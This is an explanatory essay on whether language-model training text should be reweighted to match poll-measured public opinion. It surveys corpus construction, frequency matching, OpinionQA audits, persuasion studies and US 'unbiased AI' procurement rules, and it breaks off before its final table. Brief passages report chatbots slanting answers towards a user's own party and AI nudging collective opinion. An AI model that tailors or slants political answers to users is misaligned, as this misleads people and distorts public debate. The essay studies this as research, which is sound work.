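# Should a Language Model's Training Text Match the Opinions of a Population?

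## What it means for a training corpus to represent a population

Developers train a large language model by collecting a very large body of writing, the training corpus, and adjusting the model until it is good at predicting the next word. Most of that writing comes from the public web, and the people who write on the web are not a representative sample of any country's public. The balance of views in the corpus on a contested question, such as whether a government should raise the retirement age, can therefore differ greatly from the balance in the population.

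One proposed remedy is to reweight the corpus, making some texts count for more in training and others for less, so that each view's share of the text matches its share of the population. Some critics would prefer that developers aim for factual accuracy or a wide range of views, or simply publish what went into the corpus. No developer has publicly reported reweighting a whole corpus to match opinion polls, so the evidence comes from audits of existing models, small training experiments and the much older science of surveys. All of it depends on what it means for a corpus to represent a population, which is not obvious.

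### From crawl to corpus

Few developers disclose what they trained on. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, points out that even the strongest openly released models usually come without their data. One well-documented exception is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how the institute built the model.

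The Olmo team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took 104 snapshots holding 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and anything a language classifier did not label as English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Deleting copies and near-copies reduced that to 9.7 billion.

The developers then filtered for quality with a classifier that scored each page by its resemblance to text they considered good, including answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and conversations between people and chatbots. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality tiers. They then trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and sources, and picked the proportions predicted to score best on a set of test tasks. The chosen mixture had a far larger share of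 science and software than the raw web does. Within topics, the developers repeated the highest-scoring pages and dropped the lowest. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which 76.1% came from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers, code and mathematics.

Developers already reweight training text at every stage, by language, topic and expected usefulness. One team's idea of what counts as educational can also shape a model that another team trains two years later. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a corpus of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Its developers relied on the quality filters of earlier public datasets instead of filtering the pages again. From one of those datasets, they kept only the pages with a high "educational" score, about a quarter of it.

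Training on the corpus, called pretraining, produces a base model, which does little except continue the text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it good responses to instructions, tune it towards the responses that human or automated judges prefer, and reward it for solutions that a program can check.

### Why the proportions carry through

The corpus shapes the model's answers through the way pretraining penalises mistakes. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong prediction receives a large penalty.

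Suppose the words "the retirement age should" continue with "rise" in 70% of their appearances in the corpus and with "stay" in the other 30%. A model that gives "rise" the probability *m*, and "stay" the remainder, has an average penalty of

−0.7 × ln(*m*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *m*)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.61, when *m* is exactly 0.7. It rises to 0.76 if the model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.9, and to 0.69 if it gives 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards frequency matching, which means giving each answer as often as it appears in the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a base model estimates the probability distribution of its training text, and that training has not reached a minimum if scaling a group of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the penalty.

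People can phrase the same opinion in thousands of ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether the match holds for meanings as well as single words. They asked models the same question many times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that answer was right. Base models did well when they replied in a word or a sentence. Among questions where about 70% of the replies agreed, the agreed answer was right about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning in post-training broke the match, and so did letting the model reason step by step before answering. These questions had correct answers, so the result supports a link between text and opinions only by analogy.

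The proportions of opinions in the training text influence a base model's answers but don't fully determine them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. Post-training can then change the base model's answers further.

### Miniature, coverage and standing for others

If the proportions matter, it is natural to want representative ones, but "representative" has several meanings. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022), in *Approaches to Representativeness in Previous Corpus Linguistic Research*, list ten meanings that linguists have given to "a representative corpus", including the view that no corpus can be representative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word through the history of statistics and government, and three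 of the meanings they find apply directly to training text.

The most familiar meaning of representation is the miniature. In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a survey could use a sample instead of a full count, provided the sample was an "approximate miniature" of the population, with each group in its true proportion. He compared the two to a small barrel and a large one. If every test shows the same contents in both, an observer can study the small barrel to draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy argue that no miniature can match on everything, because there are endless characteristics to match, along with all their combinations. They cite a Borges story in which the founders of a congress of the whole world cannot settle whether a certain delegate represents cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards. Somebody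 has to choose which characteristics count, and matching a corpus to opinion polls means choosing the answers to a particular list of questions.

Coverage is a different ideal from proportionality. The linguist Douglas Biber, in a 1993 paper excerpted in the teaching unit *Corpus representativeness and balance*, defined representativeness as the extent to which a sample includes the full range of variability in a population. By this standard, a view that 1% of people hold should appear in enough text for a model to learn it properly, which may well take more than 1% of the corpus. The Apertus developers take a similar approach. Xu and colleagues call pluralism a founding goal and pursue broad coverage of languages and cultures, but they don't promise to represent each group in proportion to its share of the world's population. The first version was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages.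 The two ideals conflict when groups differ in size. For example, Chasalow and Levy mention researchers who call a dataset representative when every subgroup of users is equally large, which distorts the subgroups' actual proportions.

In the political sense, to represent people is to stand for them, and resembling them is only one possible qualification. Chasalow and Levy give the example of crop reporting. In 1862 an American farming magazine asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local harvest, and the Department of Agriculture soon took up the method. The reporters were chosen because they were unusually discerning, not because they were typical farmers. By the 1920s the figures had proved unreliable, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and officials began asking farmers only about their own farms. This made it very important whether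 the farmers who answered resembled those who did not.

A quality filter follows the 1862 meaning of "represent", while opinion matching follows the meaning from the 1920s. The filter keeps a page because it looks well made, whether or not its author is typical. Neither I nor Chasalow and Levy claim that either meaning is the correct one.

Chasalow and Levy do not choose one meaning of "representative" over the others. They advise that the word is rarely enough on its own, so writers should say of whom and in what respect.

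A developer who trains on an unweighted crawl of the web is still choosing what the corpus represents, because the crawl has its own ratio of sources. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that every corpus represents some variety of language, whether or not anyone chose it. By a variety they mean a population of texts defined by who produced them (dialect), in what setting (register) and when (period). They remark that a few emails and conversations from Great Britain represent British English, "just not very well". Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, gives the example of a corpus that is 60% Wikipedia, 20% news since 1987 and 20% social media. This corpus is a sample of one mixture of language, and different ratios would make it a sample of another.

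Older corpus builders at least defined what they were sampling. The compilers of the Brown corpus, an early collection of American English, set out to sample everything published in English in the United States in 1961, and drew their texts from two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. Biber criticized less careful projects because, without a defined population, there is no way to judge whether a sample represents it. Even a perfect sample of published English would be a sample of texts, whereas opinion polls sample people.

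### The target, written out

The proposal to match opinions becomes clearer in symbols. Take a question *q* and one of its possible answers *a*. Give each document *i* in the corpus a weight *wᵢ*, which says how much it counts in training. Let *sᵢ*(*q*, *a*) be 1 if document *i* supports answer *a* and 0 if it does not, and let *rᵢ*(*q*) be 1 if the document supports any answer to *q* at all. For simplicity, each document supports at most one answer. The weighted corpus share of *a* is then

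*C*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *wᵢ* *sᵢ*(*q*, *a*) ÷ Σ *wᵢ* *rᵢ*(*q*)

where both sums run over all documents. Let *P*(*a* | *q*) be the share of the reference population, the group of people whose views serve as the target, that gives answer *a*. The target is

*C*(*a* | *q*) = *P*(*a* | *q*)

for every answer to every question on some chosen list.

Most documents, such as recipes and software manuals, take no position on a given question and don't count toward the sums for it. Documents that do take a position often do so on several questions. Each document has only one weight, so reducing an essay's weight because of its position on immigration also reduces the weight of whatever it argues about taxes.

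The formula also does not specify how views should be combined. Suppose half the public favours higher taxes and the other half favours stricter gun laws. If the same half of the documents in a corpus favoured both measures, the corpus would match the public on each question but misrepresent which views people hold together. People without an opinion are also hard to represent. Pollsters routinely record "don't know", but people rarely write online that they have no view on a question such as the retirement age.

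### People, authors and documents

The left side of the equation counts documents and the right side counts people, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that 10 of 100 people hold view A, and each writes 20 documents about it. The other 90 hold view B, but only 45 of them write anything, at 2 documents each.

| Unit counted | View A | View B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90 | 10% |
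| Authors | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Documents | 200 | 90 | 69% |

A model that matched the frequencies of this corpus would give view A more than two thirds of the time, although nine people in ten reject it. This would happen even though nobody in the example has lied and no filter has removed anything. The gap can be wider when we count words instead of documents. If the documents for A run to 1,000 words and those for B to 250, A has about 90% of the words, roughly the same as the share of people who reject it.

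The gap has two causes, and they need different corrections. The first is that people who hold view A write more per person. A developer could correct for this by giving every author the same total weight, so that each A document counts for one twentieth and each B document for one half. View A would then fall to 18%, its share of authors. The second cause is that 45 people wrote nothing. To bring view A down to 10%, the developer has to raise the weight of each B document from one half to one, so that each B author represents two people, themselves and someone silent. The text doesn't show that the silent people exist, so the developer needs a poll to find that out, and has to assume that they would have expressed the view roughly as the authors did.

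Linguists faced the same difficulty long before language models. In a 1992 paper excerpted in *Corpus representativeness and balance*, Sue Atkins, Jeremy Clear and Nicholas Ostler observed that language has no obvious unit to sample, since words, sentences and texts would all do. They added that a large part of any community rarely writes at length, and they distinguished the language people produce from the language they receive. A newspaper column has one author and perhaps a million readers, so a compiler interested in what people read would weight it very differently from one interested in what people write. Developers who build corpora from the web settle this weighting largely by accident. When the Olmo team deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the documents at that stage, an article that a hundred sites had reprinted was reduced to one document.

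### Who writes and what the text says

A training corpus can represent a population by matching its demographics, so that groups such as women, the old or rural residents each supply a share of the text equal to their share of the population. It can also match the population's opinions, whoever expresses them. Matching demographics may not match opinions, though Grieve and colleagues expect that balancing text from different social groups will bring in a wider range of viewpoints and align models better with the general values of a society.

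That is plausible as a tendency, but a corpus can match a population's demographics without matching its opinions, and the reverse. Suppose half the adults in a country are under 40, and 60% of the younger half and 20% of the older half support a new law, which makes 40% overall. A developer arranges for each half to supply half of the text, including half of the documents about the law. But supporters are keener to write about the law, and they produce 90% of the younger group's documents about it and 50% of the older group's. The corpus matches the population by age but shows 70% support for the law. If the developer instead discards everything by the older half and selects from the rest until 40% of the documents about the law favour it, the corpus matches the population's opinion but contains nothing written by the older half.

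That second corpus lacks anything the list of questions did not cover, including how older people talk. Grieve and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on American English, which would be more likely to misread a British user's "boot" or "underground". Matching the poll numbers would not prevent those misreadings.

Grieve and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on a socially balanced corpus of English could still express racist views, because some English texts do. They suggest deliberately giving more weight to the language of groups that society has disadvantaged, or whose outlook it wants to encourage. A corpus weighted this way would no longer match the population as it is.

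## The case for matching the public's opinions

The case for matching a corpus to the public's current opinions has to be pieced together from company statements, audits of models and academic proposals, most of which stop short of calling for a matched corpus. The argument is roughly that a model trained on opinionated text will pick up some mix of opinions, and that this mix now depends on who happens to publish, which gives it no authority. Polls offer a mix that anyone can check, and a model that followed them would not pull its large audience towards one group's views.

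### A mix that nobody chose

A developer can't avoid the problem by telling the model to stay neutral. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that a question of opinion has no correct response to train towards, and that even a refusal expresses an opinion. If the developer uses web text as it is, the mix of opinions depends on how much each group writes. In the earlier example, a tenth of the people wrote more than two thirds of the documents. It is not clear why writing more should give them two thirds of a model's answers, when hardly anyone would accept it as a reason to give them two thirds of the votes.

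*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, warned that large collections of internet text overrepresent "hegemonic viewpoints", the views of dominant groups, and contain biases that could harm marginalised people. Matching the text to polls might not satisfy these critics, since it would preserve the public's prejudices. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that inequality shapes people's opinions, so copying the distribution of those opinions can reproduce existing exclusions while appearing neutral.

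The complaint about authority applies to developers as well as to web authors. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) states that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come close to naming a population average as the goal. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view" and not his own beliefs (Fortune, 2025).

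According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Carlson then tested the idea by asking whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage, as most Africans do. Altman replied that there was "a version of that", but he then described tolerance towards each user instead, saying that users should be free to hold that belief without the AI telling them they are immoral. A developer can offer that tolerance whatever the average view is.

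So the legitimacy argument is a better case against the existing mix of opinions than for a new one. Web authors have no special right to set the proportions, but that doesn't give poll respondents the right to set them.

### Influence on a large audience

Altman also told Carlson that he loses most sleep over small decisions about how a model behaves, because hundreds of millions of people talk to the model. A slight lean in a popular chatbot could move a whole public in one direction, while a similar lean in one newspaper reaches only its readers.

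Some simple arithmetic shows why matching appeals to people with this worry. Let *m* be the public's average support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *c* be the share of a model's answers that favour it. Suppose everyone asks the model once and moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the answer they hear. The new average is

(1 − *k*) × *m* + *k* × *c*

which equals the old average only when *c* = *m*. With support at 70% and *k* at 0.1, a model that always gives the majority answer raises support to 73%, and one that splits its answers evenly lowers it to 68%. A matched model leaves it at 70%.

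The result depends on everyone being equally easy to persuade and on the poll being up to date. If support later falls to 60% while the model still answers at 70%, the model pulls the average back up to 61%. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* lists this as a difficulty of the approach, because opinions shift while a model's training text stays fixed. A matched model could therefore slow a well-founded change in public opinion.

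*DeliberationBench* (2026) gives evidence of how large *k* is in practice. It measured the effect of conversations with six models on 4,088 American participants. About 44% of those who talked to a model about policy said that it had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for questions about US politics, and 1.30 points for questions about AI policy. Many people are exposed to such effects. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the pollsters asked.

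Small effects might also build up as people influence each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a social network in which 60% of users let an AI with a slight lean on abortion alter the opinions they expressed. The network's long-run average opinion always moved in the direction of the lean, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when users began almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. These figures come from a model of how people influence each other, so they show that amplification is possible but don't measure how much occurs in practice.

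*DeliberationBench* also poses a difficulty for the argument. Its participants' changes of view correlated with those in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their opinions again. If talking to a model moves people roughly where informed discussion would, leaving the average opinion unchanged is a questionable ideal. The six models also had very similar effects, which makes it less likely that each model's exact mix of opinions caused the changes.

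### OpinionQA and the use of polls as a yardstick

Anyone who wants a model to match the public's opinions needs a way to measure how well it does. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA for this purpose, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Polls are suitable because experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, and the answers come with details about the respondents. The researchers could compare a model with the US public as a whole and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. They also released their code and data so others could repeat the comparison. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief on the work, recommended the method to policymakers as a quantitative way to evaluate models.

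The researchers put each question to nine models from two developers, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer letter. They then measured how far those probabilities were from the public's answers. One question asks what priority the federal government should give to more spending on education. About 54% of respondents chose "a top priority", 34% chose important but not top, 8% chose lower and 4% said the government should not do it. These answers have an order, so a model that is one step off should lose less than a model that is three steps off. The Wasserstein distance, *W*, captures this by counting how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with *N* possible answers, the score is

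1 − *W* ÷ (*N* − 1)

and the researchers averaged it over all questions. A perfect match scores 1. On the education question, a model that always answered "a top priority" would score 0.79, and one that always answered "should not be done" would score 0.21. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four answers would score 0.71 without having learned anything about the public.

None of the nine models matched Americans' opinions well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any model. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The scores below are for two OpenAI models, the base model ada and the post-trained text-davinci-003.

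| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |

Base models came closest to the opinions of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to those of people who were liberal, wealthy, well educated and not religious. But text-davinci-003 was further than ada from every group in the table, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, while even people of the same party disagree. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group helped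 a little, but didn't remove any of the disparities between groups. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds the same pattern in its review of later work, along with evidence that the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

The findings about groups may have a more mundane explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that many favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, base models gave each answer almost the same probability, whatever the question. Such a model will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. In the Pew data, those groups include moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. People over 65 are the least evenly divided age group, and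 widowed people are the least evenly divided group by marital status.

Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the answers, and their results held up. But the apparent closeness of early base models to poorer Americans may still reflect how those Americans answer polls more than anything the models learned from the web. That explanation also predicts a stable ranking of groups, so the shuffling doesn't rule it out.

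*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied OpinionQA to reward models, which score an assistant's possible replies during post-training. The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was broadly similar across seven of these models, which came closest to the opinions of Southerners with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, so evenly divided answers might explain part of this ranking too.

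Tests of recent models show large differences between developers. The research studio Convovo required each model to make a single recommendation in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%, but the consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose when Convovo asked the same question.

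*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' positions with the results of 48 Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 agreed with the winning side 97.9% of the time and Grok 60.4%. Most models were closest to left-wing parties on a general policy questionnaire, but closest to centre and centre-right parties on the referendums. Even GPT-5.4's score does not show that it matches the public as the target equation defines it, because a model that always backs the winner gives no weight to the losing side, which may have had 45% of the vote.

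Matching the public's opinions is a standard that can be only partly checked. The public's opinions are well documented, but the opinions a model expresses can change with the order of the answers or the choice of questionnaire.

### Distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, turned this kind of comparison into a possible goal. They describe several ways for a model to reflect a range of values. It could present all the reasonable answers to a question, or adopt a particular perspective on request. Under their third option, distributional pluralism, the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. If *M*(*a* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q*, the goal is

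*M*(*a* | *q*) = *P*(*a* | *q*)

This condition applies to the model's answers, not its training text. But if a model perfectly reproduced the frequencies of opinions in its training text, a corpus that matched the public would produce a model that did too. Sorensen and colleagues themselves suggest this route, and expect a model trained on more text from the target population to represent it better.

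They recommend distributional pluralism only when the model has to simulate a population or otherwise stand in for its views, as when a researcher might test a survey on a model before paying for human respondents. For a general assistant such as ChatGPT, they ask who the target population would be. They also warn that a matched model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, that many open-ended questions have no polling data, and that random variation is unwelcome where developers need tight control over behaviour.

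Even for these limited uses, the model may not need to give each answer as often as the public does. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tried two ways of predicting how 20 groups of Americans had answered 84 policy questions. They asked GPT-4o mini either to play a member of the group, 20 times over, or to estimate the percentages directly. The direct estimate was closer to the real answers in 77% of cases, and the role-play made each group look far more uniform than it was. A model can evidently contain some information about how opinion divides without giving its own answers in the same proportions, which weakens one of the practical reasons for matching.

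Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small post-trained model directly on the Pew percentages. On questions the model had not seen, its average distance from the public fell from 0.22 to 0.13. In a similar experiment, Jo trained a model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which unintentionally reduced its creative ability.

### Who wants what

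Santurkar and colleagues measure the gap but do not ask developers to close it. They write that "exactly matching the opinions of the US population may not be desirable", and they describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding failures, not a benchmark to optimise. Elle likewise calls the study of reward models exploratory rather than prescriptive.

OpenAI wants its models to reflect the public more closely, but it pursues this through the rules for its assistants rather than the pretraining corpus. For *Collective alignment*, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those implied by OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and deferred or rejected others.

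Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, do reweight training data to match a population, but on a much smaller scale. Their data is people's judgements of whether a text is offensive or hateful. When a group is under-represented among the labellers, they duplicate its labels until its share of the data matches its share of the population. In simulations, this corrected errors in the model's stated probabilities caused by an unrepresentative pool of labellers. The method requires information about who gave each label, and web pages rarely include their author's age or politics.

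Grieve and colleagues come closest to proposing a rule for whole corpora, but their rule balances authors rather than opinions. No developer has yet publicly endorsed the stronger rule of matching a whole corpus to polls.

### A vote and an answer

Suppose a developer did match the public's opinions, and 40% of the public wants a higher retirement age. Counting each person once is a fair way to decide a referendum on the question, because the country needs one retirement age and everyone has to live with it. But someone who asks a chatbot whether the age should rise is not choosing for anyone else. The matched model would, at random, tell four in ten people who asked that it should rise and the other six in ten that it should not, and none of them would learn how the public divides or why.

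The people who answered Pew's poll did not agree to have their answers used this way. They gave their opinions on pensions, not on what a chatbot should tell strangers. OpenAI's survey, though limited, did ask people how a model should behave.

A model can also match the public overall while serving each user badly. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that no user sees the full spread of a model's answers. If a country were split evenly between two parties and a chatbot told every voter what their own party thinks, its answers overall would match the public perfectly, but no voter would hear any disagreement from it. Princeton CITP found a small effect of this kind among 160 ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterms. When the chatbot's memory of past conversations was switched on, its answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of a tenth of a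 standard deviation.

Defenders of matching can reply that any default mix faces the same question. A base model trained on an unweighted crawl also gives conflicting answers, and how often it gives each one depends partly on who posts most. Anyone who objects to a model that answers in proportion to the public's opinions should object at least as strongly to one that answers in proportion to the web's. This is a good reply to a developer who leaves the mix alone. It is weaker against one whose assistant sets out the main positions and the reasons for them, because that assistant doesn't pick a single answer.

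Even then, an answer contains some mix of views, because the assistant still has to decide which arguments come first and how much space each one gets. Princeton CITP found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and attributed the partisan slant mainly to what the answers emphasised. The proportions of opinions in a corpus could plausibly affect that emphasis, and a developer does need a defensible default for it. But polls are an awkward guide. A developer who knows that 40% of people want a higher retirement age still can't tell from that whether the cost of pensions deserves two sentences or five.

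## The case for accuracy, range of views or disclosure instead

One alternative to matching public opinion is to select training text for its reliability. A developer could then decide how much space the cost of pensions deserves without asking the public. If the best forecasts show the pension fund running out in twelve years, an answer about the retirement age should probably mention it, however few people know. Other critics of opinion matching want the corpus to cover every serious position in useful detail, or want developers to disclose the mix of views without changing it.

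### Reliable text

The number of people who believe something can be good evidence that it is true, but only under demanding conditions. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out the favourable case. If 1,001 people judge a factual claim independently, and each has a 52% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. That falls to about 10% if each person has only a 48% chance of being right.

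The majority's reliability also depends on whether people form their views independently. Suppose the same 1,001 people get their view from 11 newspapers with 91 readers each, and each newspaper has a 52% chance of being right. The majority is now right only about 55% of the time, because the crowd contains just 11 separate judgements. Beliefs about pension finances are probably closer to this case, since few people have looked at the forecasts themselves. A poll doesn't show how independent people's views are, so a developer can't tell from the percentages how strong they are as evidence.

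Developers who filter for quality also assume that some text is worth more than other text, however many people agree with it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) explain in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that developers filter because much of a raw web crawl consists of privacy policies copied from site to site, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. Developers use quality filters like the Olmo team's to keep such text out.

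The researchers rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model, to see which kinds of text it scored highly. They trained a classifier on about 240 million words from books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit, and the same amount of random web text. The classifier learned to use words and short phrases to distinguish the two groups, and it labeled about 92% of test documents correctly. A page's quality score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page is not random web text.

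They then scored opinion pieces from American high school newspapers. Pieces about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, after allowing for length and style. Doubling a piece's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words like "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. These features have little to do with whether a piece is true. The scores also did not correlate with factuality ratings of news sources, and they were higher for newspapers from wealthier and more urban areas. Because the filter selected for polish, its use is weak evidence that selecting for accuracy works.

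People who prefer polls will ask who decides what counts as reliable. Gururangan and colleagues think anyone who builds a corpus adopts some belief about whose language is good. A panel of experts might do better than a classifier trained on Wikipedia, but someone still has to choose the experts, and the public may have no say in that choice, whereas a poll at least counts everyone the same way.

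But other people can check a judge's ratings of reliability. Gururangan and colleagues compared the GPT-3 filter with independent ratings and showed that it ignored factuality, although they note that the raters have assumptions of their own. Opinion matching also needs judges, because people have to write the poll questions and decide which documents support which answer.

I find this reply convincing for questions of fact, but it doesn't apply to questions of value. Two people can agree on every pension forecast and still disagree about the retirement age, because one worries more about builders with bad backs and the other about young taxpayers. Selecting accurate text would give both better information, but it can't settle how much of the corpus should go to each side.

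### The US rules on "truth-seeking" models

The US government has made accuracy a condition for the language models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only models developed in line with two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

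The order does not specify what training data should contain. The phrase "developed in accordance with" the principles could cover the choice of text, but the order leaves the method to developers. It also lets vendors be transparent about any ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The order applies only to federal purchases, since the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

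On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. In this guidance, OMB tells agencies to request "model, system, and/or data cards", which are short documents summarising how a product was built and tested. OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three. For some uses, an agency may also ask what the vendor did during pretraining that affects factual accuracy. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

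Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the guidance includes no question about where the training data came from. She argues that a model's answers reflect how often views appear in its data, not how accurate they are, so buyers need to know how the vendor sourced the data. She goes too far in saying that models have no way to determine what is factual, because developers now reward them in post-training for answers that a program can check. But her point holds well enough for contested political questions, for which no such program exists.

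On 17 June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause with a stronger rule. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the draft would have barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments in a model's answers, including through "training data selection". The final clause of 28 September dropped that ban, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

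A GSA clause now requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy and objectivity, as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The word "train" covers the corpus in principle, but the clause doesn't say which text to use. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow.

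The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo in which the Pentagon calls compliance with the order and the OMB guidance mandatory and supplies template contract language. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, buyers may ask about model training, and a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer.

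Under these rules, a developer who matched a corpus to polls might count as intentionally building in partisan judgments, because the developer would be deliberately deciding how much partisan text the model learns from. Publishing the corpus weights might satisfy the exception for judgments that users can readily see. A developer who trained on an unweighted crawl and accidentally got a larger partisan slant would have a simpler defence, because the order's neutrality rule depends on intent.

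The order also illustrates the worry about who judges reliability, since everyone in this dispute says they want accuracy but they disagree about which models have it. Its opening section treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts facts, and counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it, though many social scientists study both as empirical questions. Critics have also applied the order's standard to the government's own purchases. Hickok belongs to a coalition that told OMB that Grok, xAI's model, breaks the order, citing answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. She wrote in March 2026 that the administration was still expanding Grok's use.

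### Enough text for every serious view

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing a range of views in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who know only their own side of a question don't know even that side well, and that they need to hear the other side from people who believe it. He added that if either of two opinions deserves extra encouragement, it is the one held by the minority at that time and place, whereas proportional matching would give that opinion less text than the majority's.

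Mill's argument applies fairly directly to a training corpus. A model that learns a minority position mainly from its opponents' summaries will probably describe that position poorly. Biber's definition of representativeness and the Apertus developers' aim of broad coverage also support including a range of views. Sorensen and colleagues describe, as one option, an assistant that presents all the reasonable answers to a question, and such an assistant must have learned those answers.

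Coverage depends on the amount of text, while matching depends on its share. Suppose a model needs *F* documents in favour of a view to learn to state it well, and the corpus has *T* documents that take a position on the question. The view's share must then be at least

*F* ÷ *T*

whatever the number of people who hold it. The table takes a view held by 2% of people and assumes that *F* is 500. That figure is made up for illustration, and the real one would vary with the model and with how complicated the view is.

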